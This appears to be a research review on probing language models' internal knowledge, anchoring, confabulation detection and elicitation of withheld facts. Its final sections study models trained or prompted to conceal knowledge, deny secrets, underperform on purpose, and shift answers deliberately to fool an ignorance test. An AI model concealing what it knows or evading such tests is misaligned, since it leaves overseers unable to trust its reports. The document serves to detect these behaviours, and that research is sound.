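*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like direct evidence that answers change while internal representations do not. The researchers used their method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), to test 21 open models on true statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

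In the behavioural test, a model first judged each statement on its own as true, false or neither, then judged it again after reading 100 other statements. In one condition, the other statements described invented things the model could not have encountered before, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". In another, they came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom. The cues were therefore irrelevant but not true, and they contained no anchor. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model judged true the first time but not the second.

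| Subject | Invented statements (two sets), answers | Fictional statements, answers | Highest rate in any condition, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City locations | 0.51 and 0.53 | 0.27 | below 0.02 |
| Word definitions | 0.49 and 0.67 | 0.34 | below 0.08 |

These are medians across the models. For medicines, the probe's rate stayed below 0.04.

The two tests changed different things, so together they do not show that about half of the models' answers changed while their knowledge stayed the same. In the behavioural test, the 100 statements were in the prompt and could affect everything that the model computed afterwards. In the probe test, they were not in the prompt. Dies and colleagues took the activations for each statement on its own, relabelled the invented or fictional statements in the training data as "true", and trained a new probe. The model's activations were identical before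 and after the relabelling, and only the probe changed.

The training labels also make a low retraction rate likely. In every condition the real true statements kept the label "true", so each new probe learned to accept statements of the same kind as the ones in the test. Its retraction rate measures how far the boundary between "true" and "not true" moves when other statements are also labeled "true", not whether reading 100 strange sentences changes what a model represents.

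The behavioural rate may overstate how much the models' judgements changed. "Neither true nor false" counts as a retraction, but a model might reasonably choose it after reading 100 sentences about places that do not exist, since the next place could be invented too. The prompt also always listed "true" as option a, so a model that became less likely to choose that letter would appear to have retracted its judgements.

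For a fair comparison, researchers would train one probe on the original labels and leave it unchanged. They would then apply the probe to each true statement with and without the 100 sentences in front, and compare the change in its output with the change in the model's answers.

### A fixed probe with and without the anchor

The same design would test whether an anchor changes what a model represents:

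1. Train a probe on right and wrong answers to numerical questions, including many that the model gets wrong, so that the right answer and the model's preferred answer often differ.
2. Fix the probe's weights.
3. Score every candidate answer after the control prompt, and again after a low and a high anchor.
4. Compare the change in the probe's scores with the change in the model's probabilities for the same candidates.

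In the earlier example, the diffuse model's most probable answer changes from 72 to 64 when the slot machine stops on 64. On the control prompt, a probe might score 64 at 0.2, 72 at 0.3 and 78 at 0.9. If the scores stay the same after the anchor, the model still represents 78 as the right age, and the anchor has affected only its answer. If the score for 64 rises to 0.7 and the score for 78 falls to 0.5, either the anchor has changed what the model represents as true, or the probe partly tracks the model's answer and has moved with it.

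| Model's answer | Fixed probe | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifts | Steady, right answer on top | The anchor changed the choice, and the shift was a false alarm about missing knowledge |
| Shifts | Steady, no clear favourite | The probe found no knowledge to begin with, which fits the proposed test |
| Shifts | Shifts | The anchor changed the representation, or the probe follows the coming answer |
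| Steady | Shifts | The probe reacts to wording, or the model does not use what the probe reads |
| Steady | Steady | The anchor was too weak to reveal anything |

The first two outcomes matter most for the proposed test. If large shifts usually occurred when the probe scored no answer clearly above the others, susceptibility would be a reasonable sign of missing knowledge. If they often occurred when the probe still ranked the right answer first, the test's third premise, that only weak knowledge explains a shift, would be false for the model being tested.

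The probe has to stay fixed because retraining it for each prompt can itself create differences. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different sets of instructions for the ally-and-rival game. Probes retrained for each set had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed the difference between activations for true and false statements with and without added text, which was sometimes random words. The direction of this difference was never quite the same with the text as without it. Because they recomputed the difference each time, their results do not show how a fixed probe's readings would change.

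### Fixed probes and other cues

Schouten and colleagues ran much of this experiment with sentences instead of numbers. They trained probes on answers to school science questions without any supporting facts, then read the same probes after adding relevant facts, unrelated facts or strings of random characters. They divided the size of the change caused by irrelevant text by the size of the change caused by relevant facts, a ratio that would ideally be 0. If relevant facts raise a reading from 0.50 to 0.75 and unrelated ones lower it to 0.30, the ratio is 0.8.

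| Source of the reading (Llama 2 7B) | Random characters | Unrelated facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own output | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, trained without facts | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of averages, trained without facts | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, trained with relevant facts | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages, trained with relevant facts | 0.51 | 0.61 |

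Irrelevant text moved both the first logistic-regression probe and the model's own output about as much as relevant facts did. This looks like the outcome where both shift, but a good part of the probe's movement came from the probe rather than from what the model represented, because probes trained with relevant facts in the prompt were much steadier on the same model. The ratio also ignores direction, so small random movements add up instead of cancelling out. Llama 2 is an old model, and current models may not resemble it.

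In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much steadier readings in a newer and larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They trained their probe to separate right from wrong answers both in ordinary prompts and in prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that it would not simply follow the model's behaviour. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, after long conversations about whether the model is conscious and about the spiritual power of chakras.

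The readings stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science, which were irrelevant to these conversations, and the model's accuracy on them fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The readings reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that the probe scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78 per cent to 0. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the role the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than of a lasting change in what the model knows.

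Lampinen and colleagues measured how well the probe separated right from wrong answers over a whole set of questions, while Schouten and colleagues added up changes in individual readings. This may account for some of the disagreement, because readings can change without altering whether right answers score above wrong ones. A slot machine's number is as irrelevant to Gandhi as a talk about chakras is to physics, so based on these results, the number would probably leave a good probe's ranking of the candidate ages mostly intact in a model of this size, even when it changes the model's answer. However, this prediction is based on other cues, and long conversations differ from anchors in many ways.

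A false claim in the prompt can make a fixed probe favor wrong answers. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) trained probes to find the correct answer in a model's activations on prompts without hints, then applied them to prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a board-certified physician. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's accuracy fell below chance at the layer where the hint had the largest effect. Hints from people with less authority affected the probes' readings less. The paper concludes that the hint erased the correct answer from the model's representations.

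Jayabahu's result suggests a less drastic explanation, that the probe may have learned to predict the answer the model is about to give. Without a hint, that answer is often correct, so such a probe would fall below chance once the physician's hint changed it. Training a second probe on prompts with and without hints, always labelled with the correct answer, would help to decide between the two explanations. If this probe could still identify the correct answer after the physician's hint, the hint had not erased it.

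## Detecting confabulated answers

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. Confabulated answers therefore change with irrelevant details by definition, so observing this would not be a discovery. The open questions are whether answers that change with the seed also change with a number from a slot machine, and how often such answers are wrong.

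In one of their examples, a version of Llama 2 gave four different answers when asked four times what a protein called STARD10 does, from controlling a growth pathway to maintaining the cell's skeleton. The reference answer is that the protein transports lipids.

An answer can be a confabulation even if an irrelevant number in the prompt, such as one from a slot machine, doesn't change it. Such a number can change the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, whereas changing the seed only draws another answer from the same probabilities. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to 64, 72 and 78 as Gandhi's age at death, its answers will be arbitrary even if no slot machine number changes those probabilities. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may be like this, since it seems to ignore random numbers on questions it cannot answer.

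Arbitrary answers can also be correct. The model that gave inconsistent answers about the target of sotorasib sometimes named the correct one, and that answer depended on the seed as much as the wrong one did. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, define confabulations more loosely, as arbitrary and "possibly wrong". Under either definition, a sensitivity test can show that an answer is arbitrary, but a researcher still has to infer that it is wrong.

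Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats every time. Semantic entropy could not detect these errors anyway, because it is 0 when all the answers agree.

They nonetheless counted every wrong answer in their tests, arbitrary or not. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier could in principle have caught both kinds of error, so they conclude that a large share of the errors were arbitrary. The open models they tested date from 2023, and the share may be different now.

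### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

Models sometimes make the same error repeatedly even though they have the facts they need to avoid it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, although the car has to get there too. The models presumably know this, but in their training text, short distances usually go with walking.

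Hu and colleagues built ScientistQA to study such errors with checkable facts. Each of its 2,925 questions asks a model to choose between two similar scientists, using a description that fits both until a final fact rules one out. Separate questions check whether the model knows the facts that distinguish them. When the prompt gave only the scientists' names, between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the choices were wrong, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of these errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly.

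Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, offer an explanation and a detector based on it. In one example, the model has to say whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The record label fits both men, but Tong and colleagues suggest the training text may link it more strongly to Clapton.

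In their account, the odds of the right answer depend on the product of two ratios: how common the right association was in training relative to the wrong one, and how strongly the question's words go with the right association relative to the wrong one. If the wrong association was three times as common, the question's words must go with the right one more than three times as strongly for the right answer to be more likely.

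They tested the first ratio by training three small models further on sentences about 50 pairs of invented people. In the most uneven version, an institution appeared in 28 of the 40 sentences about one person and in 2 of the 40 about the other. Mentioning that institution in a later prompt shifted all three models towards the first person, even though the prompt linked both people to it. The effect was almost nine times as large in one model as in another, but in all three it grew as the training text became more uneven.

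### Size and direction of the change

To find out how much an answer depends on a keyword, Tong and colleagues neutralise it. They replace the numbers that represent the keyword at the model's input with the average for the model's whole vocabulary, and leave the rest of the question as it was. They then measure

change = margin before − margin after

where the margin is the log probability of the wrong scientist's name minus that of the right one, each averaged over the fragments of the name. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions whose facts it knew.

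| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 454 | 612 |
| Change after neutralising a keyword | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Change after neutralising other words of the same length | 0.037 | 0.000 |

Right answers depended on keywords about as much as wrong ones did, so the size of the change does not distinguish them. Tong and colleagues averaged the changes, which let those in opposite directions cancel out, and then dropped the sign. Individual changes, including those in the last row, may therefore be larger than the averages in the table.

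The direction of the change is more informative. In another example, the model chose Peter Higgs when the correct answer was Stephen Hawking, with a margin of 0.67 in favour of Higgs. Removing "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, in favour of Hawking. On a question that the model had correctly answered with Shinya Yamanaka, removing the most influential phrase changed the margin from −1.63 to −0.01, so the model still favoured Yamanaka, but only barely.

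Tong and colleagues checked this on 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly, each containing a keyword that favoured the right scientist and another that favoured the wrong one. The model gave the right answer in 37.9 per cent of repeated attempts at the full question. Neutralising the misleading keyword raised this to 52.4 per cent, and neutralising the helpful one lowered it to 15.4 per cent. Without either keyword, it was 25.9 per cent.

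### The two-stage detector

The detector looks for this difference in four steps:

1. Split the question into two-word pieces, neutralise each in turn, and measure how the model's preference between its own answer and a rival answer changes.
2. Delete the piece with the largest effect.
3. Repeat the first step on the shortened question.
4. Give the five largest changes from each round, together with the model's activations, to a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong.

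The table compares its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B with that of three methods that use the model's activations and three that compare repeated answers. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems.

| Method | What it uses | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage keyword removal | Changes to the question, activations | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 |
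| Aiersilan-style probe | Activations | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 0.573 | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| SeSE | Repeated answers | 0.560 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 |

On known facts, keyword removal found most of the errors, while semantic entropy was barely better than guessing. But keyword removal used a classifier trained on hundreds of answers that Tong and colleagues had marked right or wrong, whereas semantic entropy needs no marked answers.

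The detector also gets a rival answer. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the model's answer and its rival are a fixed pair, one of which is right, so the classifier only has to judge which of the two looks better. In ordinary use, nobody supplies a pair that is sure to contain the right answer. Without the rival, the AUROC was still good, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.866 on a slightly different selection of ScientistQA questions, and from 0.965 to 0.896 on a selection from TriviaQA.

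It is also unclear how much neutralising keywords helps. A classifier that used only Llama's activations for the two answers, with the question intact, scored 0.894 on known facts. Adding the changes in activations caused by neutralising keywords raised this to 0.910. The gain was larger for a Qwen model (0.762 to 0.853), and larger still when the Qwen classifier was applied without retraining to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings (0.627 to 0.829). For Llama on familiar material, most of the advantage over the other probes seems to come from something other than neutralising keywords, perhaps from having both answers to compare.

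Finally, the keywords are part of the question. "Warner Bros. Records" resembles an irrelevant cue, since it is true of both musicians and should not affect the choice, but the clause about the All-Stars determines the answer. Removing such keywords changes the question, so the detector's success is not evidence that an irrelevant cue, such as a slot machine's number, would work.

### Adding a neutral sentence

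*Shaking to Reveal* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that adds text instead of removing it. A model writes a sentence meant to change the tone of a question and answer but not their content, and the detector measures how far this sentence shifts the model's activations. Luo and colleagues expect a larger shift for true answers than for false ones, the opposite of what the proposed test assumes. They reason that a model is usually confident in a true answer, so its confidence can fall, while a made-up answer has little support to begin with.

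This does not follow if the sentence lowers the logits of true and confabulated answers by the same amount. Subtracting 1 from an answer's logit lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.77 and a probability of 0.40 to 0.20. For true answers to shift more, the sentence would have to lower their logits by more.

The results cannot show whether true answers would shift more than false ones without training, because Luo and colleagues trained for that pattern. They used 100 answers marked true or false to adjust both the added sentence and the measurement so that true answers shifted more and false ones less. Training for the opposite pattern might also have worked. On Llama-3-8B, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.754 over four question sets, compared with 0.619 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA alone, the two were almost equal, with 0.791 for the detector and 0.785 for semantic entropy.

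### Four kinds of error and what an anchor would do

Tong and colleagues divide errors into knowledge deficit, wrong knowledge, context distraction and unstable inference. Any of these can produce a wrong age for Gandhi, so we can work out how an anchor should affect each. As before, suppose the slot machine's number adds 1 to the logit of the matching age.

The diffuse model from the earlier example has a knowledge deficit. It assigns similar probabilities to 64, 72 and 78, so its answer varies between attempts, and an anchor of 64 shifts 0.24 of its probability. The misinformed model, which is almost sure that Gandhi died at 64, has wrong knowledge. Its answer hardly varies, and an anchor of 78 shifts only 0.03 of its probability, but comparing the answer with an outside source would expose the error.

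As an example of context distraction, suppose the question mentions that Gandhi was 60 when he led the Salt March. A model that gives 78 a probability of 0.95 on the bare question might now give 0.90 to 60, 0.08 to 78 and 0.02 to 72. Adding the cue that the slot machine stopped on 72 then moves only 0.03 of the probability, as with the misinformed model. Removing the phrase about the Salt March brings back the right answer. But a researcher who treated that phrase as the cue would measure a shift of 0.89 and wrongly conclude that the model did not know Gandhi's age at death.

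Unstable inference can occur when the model works out the age from dates. Gandhi was born in October 1869 and died in January 1948. Subtracting the years gives 79, which is one too many because he had not yet had his birthday in 1948. A model that knows both dates but only sometimes makes this correction might give 78 a probability of 0.55 and 79 a probability of 0.45. A slot machine stopping on 79 would shift 0.24 of the probability, as much as in the diffuse model, while one stopping on 64 would shift almost none. If the model writes out its working before answering, the slot machine's number may have a different effect.

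The next table lists these predictions with the methods Tong and colleagues recommend and the share of Llama's errors they assigned to each kind. They left up to 5 per cent of the errors unclassified.

| Kind of error | Recommended method | Predicted shift after an anchor | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge deficit | Repeated answers or activations | 0.24 | 15% | 37% | 21% |
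| Wrong knowledge | Outside evidence | 0.03 | 0% | 48% | 7% |
| Context distraction | Keyword removal | 0.03 | 57% | 11% | 47% |
| Unstable inference | Repeated answers or activations | 0.24 after 79, almost 0 after 64 | 26% | 2% | 20% |

If the predictions are right, an anchor test would find much the same errors as repeated sampling and miss the rest. Wrong knowledge and context distraction together make up 54 to 59 per cent of the errors in each of the three question sets. The prediction for wrong knowledge has some support, since Owusu and Feldman found that confidently wrong models resist anchors. The prediction for knowledge deficit also has some support, at least in the extreme case of the invented quantities that Bose used. Nobody appears to have tried anchors on the other two kinds of error.

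### How well the four kinds explain the scores

Tong and colleagues sorted a model's errors on factual questions by first checking how much probability the model gave to the correct facts when asked about them separately. They called an error wrong knowledge if that probability was below 0.25, and a knowledge deficit if it was between 0.25 and 0.75. If it was above 0.75, they had the model answer the original question six more times. They classed the error as context distraction if five or six of those answers were wrong, and as unstable inference if two to four were wrong.

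The comparison within ScientistQA fits the paper's theory. Context distraction accounts for 57 per cent of the errors on known facts but only 35 per cent of those in the whole set, and the AUROC of keyword removal falls from 0.910 on known facts to 0.794 on the whole set.

The other two question sets fit less well. Only 11 per cent of the TriviaQA errors come from context distraction, yet keyword removal has its best score there. This may be because each TriviaQA pair consists of the reference answer and a wrong alternative prepared in advance, which a classifier could learn to tell apart without detecting any distraction.

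GSM8K has the opposite problem, since a large share of errors are classed as context distraction but the score is mediocre. Tong and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors build up over many steps instead of depending on one phrase. Some errors may also have been misclassified. To check whether the model could solve a problem, they gave it the sums from the worked solution with the results removed. A model that can do the sums but cannot turn the story into sums would pass this check, and its repeated errors would count as context distraction even if no phrase had misled it.

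Methods of the same type can also differ more in performance than the mix of errors would suggest. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, while SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.790. In a separate comparison, SelfCheckGPT alone scored 0.783 and keyword removal alone scored 0.732. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.821, so they seem to catch partly different errors on these problems.

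### Errors that depend on the wording but not the seed

When told to be truthful, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox". The instruction should make no difference to a fact, so the wrong answer depends on an irrelevant detail and seems to meet the definition of confabulation. But the usual way of detecting confabulation, which is to change the seed, will not reveal the error if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it gets that instruction.

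Simhi and colleagues found that, among a model's wrong answers to questions it demonstrably could answer, between 9 and 43 per cent came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Methods that withhold uncertain answers worked well on errors in general but much less well on these confident errors. Probes trained to recognise errors lost little accuracy on them. The confident errors resemble what Tong and colleagues call context distraction, and the hesitant ones resemble what they call unstable inference.

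To confirm that the models had the facts, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the average direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions a model had previously answered correctly, but only 5 to 7 per cent on questions it had always got wrong. The difference supports their sorting of errors into these two groups, although most of the errors remained. The check for knowledge included three sample questions with answers, while the later prompts included only one, so some of the errors may come from that change and not from the new instructions.

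Rewording a prompt may therefore expose errors that repeated sampling misses. Simhi and colleagues compared seven groups of natural-sounding prompts. For any two groups, the questions that a model got wrong in both made up 30 to 50 per cent of those it got wrong in either. If a model makes the same number of errors under both groups, 33 to 54 per cent of its errors under one disappear under the other. Confident errors persisted across groups more than chance would predict. For Llama on one question set, their overlap between groups was 26 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random selections of the same number of errors.

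This is the best argument for varying more than the random seed, but it concerns instructions, not numbers. If the resistance that Owusu and Feldman found in confidently wrong models also applies to numeric anchors, an anchor should have little effect on confident errors, which are the errors repeated sampling misses.

### Adding an anchor score to other scores

Since each method misses some kinds of error, a detector might use several at once. Li and colleagues propose a way to do this that limits false alarms. For each score, they count how many prompts from a set that the model answers correctly score at least as high as the new one:

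p = (1 + number scoring at least as high) / (1 + number in the set)

Suppose the set contains 99 such prompts and an anchor shifts the answers to only two of them by 0.24 or more. A new answer that shifts by 0.24 then has a p-value of 3/100, or 0.03, which can be used to decide whether to flag it. This method needs no examples of errors, but it does need questions whose answers someone has checked.

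Each additional score makes the threshold stricter. To keep false alarms at 10 per cent, a detector with one score flags an answer only if its p-value is at most 0.10, ignoring a small safety margin. With two scores, either one p-value must be at most 0.033 or both must be at most 0.067. If the anchor score only repeated what a confidence score already measured, the two p-values would be nearly equal, and the combined detector would miss errors with p-values between 0.067 and 0.10 that confidence alone would have caught.

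## Detecting knowledge a model does not state

An anchor test for unstated knowledge would have to treat a small shift as a sign of knowledge, but small shifts have several other causes.

A model may not state a fact it knows because it fails to retrieve it, or because its training or instructions make it withhold the fact. Anchors seem unlikely to help detect facts the model fails to retrieve. They might help detect numbers it withholds, but nobody appears to have tried this.

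### Facts a model fails to produce

The Volvo question came from a set of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three small open models, and added the correct answer to the list if the model had never given it. They ranked the answers with a probe and with three scores based on the model's outputs: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model assigned to "True" when judging the answer.

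For every model and every kind of question, the probe ranked more pairs of right and wrong answers correctly than any output score did. Its relative advantage over the best output score averaged 40 per cent, equivalent to ranking 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50 per cent. The advantage was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B but only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave it in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also never gave the right answer in any other wording and the answer's probability was below 0.01.

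An anchor would not uncover answers like these. Suppose the right answer is a number with a probability of 0.001, and seeing a slot machine stop on that number adds 1 to its logit. Its probability rises to only 0.0027, so it will still hardly ever appear among the model's guesses. If the model is as confident of a wrong number as it was of BMW, an anchor may barely shift its answer, but the small shift would then be evidence for the wrong number.

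Some knowledge that seems hidden can be read from a model's output logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions and separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the activations.

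Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which do not depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the 40 per cent advantage. A stronger objection comes from Villuri and colleagues, who found that when models wrote their own answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore partly detect what right answers tend to look like.

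Larger models also store facts that they often fail to retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact. For example, a model may be able to name the venue of Oasis's first gig but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

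GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the test of knowing on 25 to 33 per cent. Across models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that a model did not know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that, with the right prompt, models would also state some of the knowledge that only probes seem able to detect.

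Context relevant to the fact, such as the surrounding article or a chain of reasoning, helps in these cases. Removing a misleading keyword can also restore a correct answer. An irrelevant anchor, such as a slot machine's number, doesn't help in this way, and a model that fails to retrieve a stored number may follow the anchor as if it had never learned the number.

### Facts a model withholds

Researchers have trained models to keep harmless secrets to test ways of uncovering those secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of these models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and the third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. All three denied having the secret when asked directly.

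A second, smaller model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret. The best methods used only the audited model's text. They succeeded over 90 per cent of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender, but worked less well on the secret word. Methods that read activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. Random noise, like an anchor, has nothing to do with the secret, and adding it to the activations was largely ineffective.

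*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a later tool that uses a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The tool found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

Police psychologists have a technique for finding knowledge that a suspect denies. The Concealed Information Test mixes a true detail of the crime with plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted it to multiple-choice questions in three steps:

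1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and record its activations at the end of each option.
2. Subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, and average the result over all the questions.
3. On a new question, find the option whose activations point most strongly in this direction.

When eight models were told to answer falsely, this method identified the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time. On questions the models could not answer, it did so 28 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It also worked on models trained to conceal answers, identifying the right option 85 to 93 per cent of the time for three of them and 63 per cent for one that imitated a weaker model.

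The method can help distinguish a withheld fact from one that further training has removed. After training meant to erase a subject from Gemma 2 9B, the rate fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions the model had never been able to answer. But it cannot distinguish an erased fact from one the model never had, and Dingeto could train a model to evade the method.

### The forced-guess test

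An anchor test would look for withheld numbers without using activations. Suppose a model says it does not know how many rooms a hotel has. A researcher insists on a guess in two separate conversations. A slot machine stops on 10 in the first and on 80 in the second. If the model guesses 31 and 33, its anchoring index is 2/70, or about 0.03. If it guesses 22 and 57, the index is 35/70, or 0.5.

No published study appears to have used anchors this way, so the test is only a proposal. The closest work is Bose's comparison of known facts with invented quantities, but the model in that study had no reason to conceal anything.

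The guesses of 31 and 33 suggest that the model has stored a value, because something other than the anchor must be determining them. A model that knows a value can give it regardless of the anchor, which is why *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3 on a task outside its knowledge.

In the Bayesian formula, if the model gives both anchors the same weight w, the anchoring index equals w, and we can calculate the model's own estimate from its two guesses. The table assumes the model expects a number like the slot machine's to be about 20 rooms from the truth.

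| Guesses | Weight on the anchor | Model's own estimate | Spread of that estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 and 33 | 0.03 | 32 | 3 |
| 22 and 57 | 0.50 | 34 | 20 |

The two estimates are almost the same, but the first is much more precise. A model that places a hotel's size within about three rooms probably has some idea of what it is. If this inference is right, the test also reveals the approximate value of the withheld number.

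### Rival explanations

The first four rival explanations in the next table could make a model look as if it is withholding a number when it isn't, or lead a researcher to the wrong number. The last could hide a number the model does have. The most useful control is a set of invented hotels whose size nobody could know, described in the same way as the real one.

| Explanation | Shift for the real hotel | Shift for similar invented hotels | Further check |
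| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld number | Small | Large | A copy of the model that never learned the number |
| Firm but false belief | Small | Large | The true number |
| Default guess | Small | Small, around the same number | Questions with very different answers |
| Narrow range of plausible values | Small | Small, around various numbers | Anchors inside the range |
| Training to ignore anchors | Small | Small | Invented quantities with a wide range |
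| Shifting on purpose | Large | Large | None that is reliable |

A model that firmly believes the hotel has 32 rooms, when it has 50, would probably resist the anchors too, as Owusu and Feldman's confidently wrong models did. The researcher therefore has to check the number elsewhere. But even a false belief would contradict the model's statement that it does not know, so the possibility of a false belief matters more for recovering the fact than for detecting concealment.

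A default guess is a more serious problem, because the model may answer 32 for any hotel. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked them to write something without revealing it. When asked for a short joke, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The joke was a habit and contained no information about the secret.

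Small models also fall back on defaults when they have to choose an answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a test that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers should do about as well as chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they recognise the right answers and avoid them. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, but none scored below chance in any of the four subjects tested. Llama-3-8B chose the fifth or sixth option 58 per cent of the time, wherever the right answer was.

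The models did not score below chance when told to underperform, and ignorance does not explain this. When Cacioli instead told Qwen-2.5-7B to pick the least likely option, it answered only 2.4 per cent of the economics questions correctly, far below the 10 per cent expected by chance, so it could avoid right answers.

A model that knows only the usual size of such hotels can also resist anchors of 10 and 80, just as students who had learned only the range of African populations resisted theirs. Anchors inside the range may distinguish such a model from one that knows the exact number. Suppose the model gives equal probability to every number from 25 to 40 and none to any other. Anchors of 10 and 80 then have no effect, but anchors of 28 and 38 that each add 1 to the logit of their own number produce an index of about 0.10. A model that is nearly certain of 32 would have an index near 0 for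 both pairs. The difference is small, so detecting it would take many guesses or access to the model's probabilities.

The test cannot work if training has taught a model to ignore anchors, as it may have taught Claude Sonnet 5.5. A researcher could check for this by asking the model, with anchors, how many books are in an invented library, since the number could be anything from hundreds to millions. If the model ignores the anchors there too, its steady guess about the hotel is not evidence that it knows the answer.

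### Models that shift on purpose

A model that recognises the test could guess 22 and 57 to appear ignorant. A conformity experiment by Bose shows that a model can give answers it does not favour when told what the experiment is. Several scripted agents gave the same wrong answer about which lines matched. gpt-oss-120B agreed with them 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never agreed when the prompt left the name out. When it agreed, it sometimes stated the right answer before giving the wrong one.

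Naming the anchoring experiment did not have this effect, but the model was not instructed to hide the facts it knew. It may behave differently when given that instruction.

A model that tries to hide a word can still leave traces of it in its writing. In the experiment with secret words, a model acting as reader tested for this by picking which of two stories went with a given word. With Claude Opus 4.6 as both writer and reader, the reader was right 78 per cent of the time when the writer was told not to reveal the word. When the writer was also told to avoid anything associated with the word, accuracy fell to 25 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. To hide "patience", for instance, the writer described a man who smashed a plate and drove too fast. Reversing the reader's choices would have given the right answer 75 per cent of the time.

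A model hiding the number 32 might similarly avoid guesses near 32 more than it does for invented hotels. However, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, give less reason for optimism. They made models hide what they knew about harmless topics such as athletes or cities, then trained classifiers to detect the concealment from stories on unrelated subjects. The classifiers were over 95 per cent accurate on models trained to hide their knowledge, but no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion parameters that was prompted to hide it.

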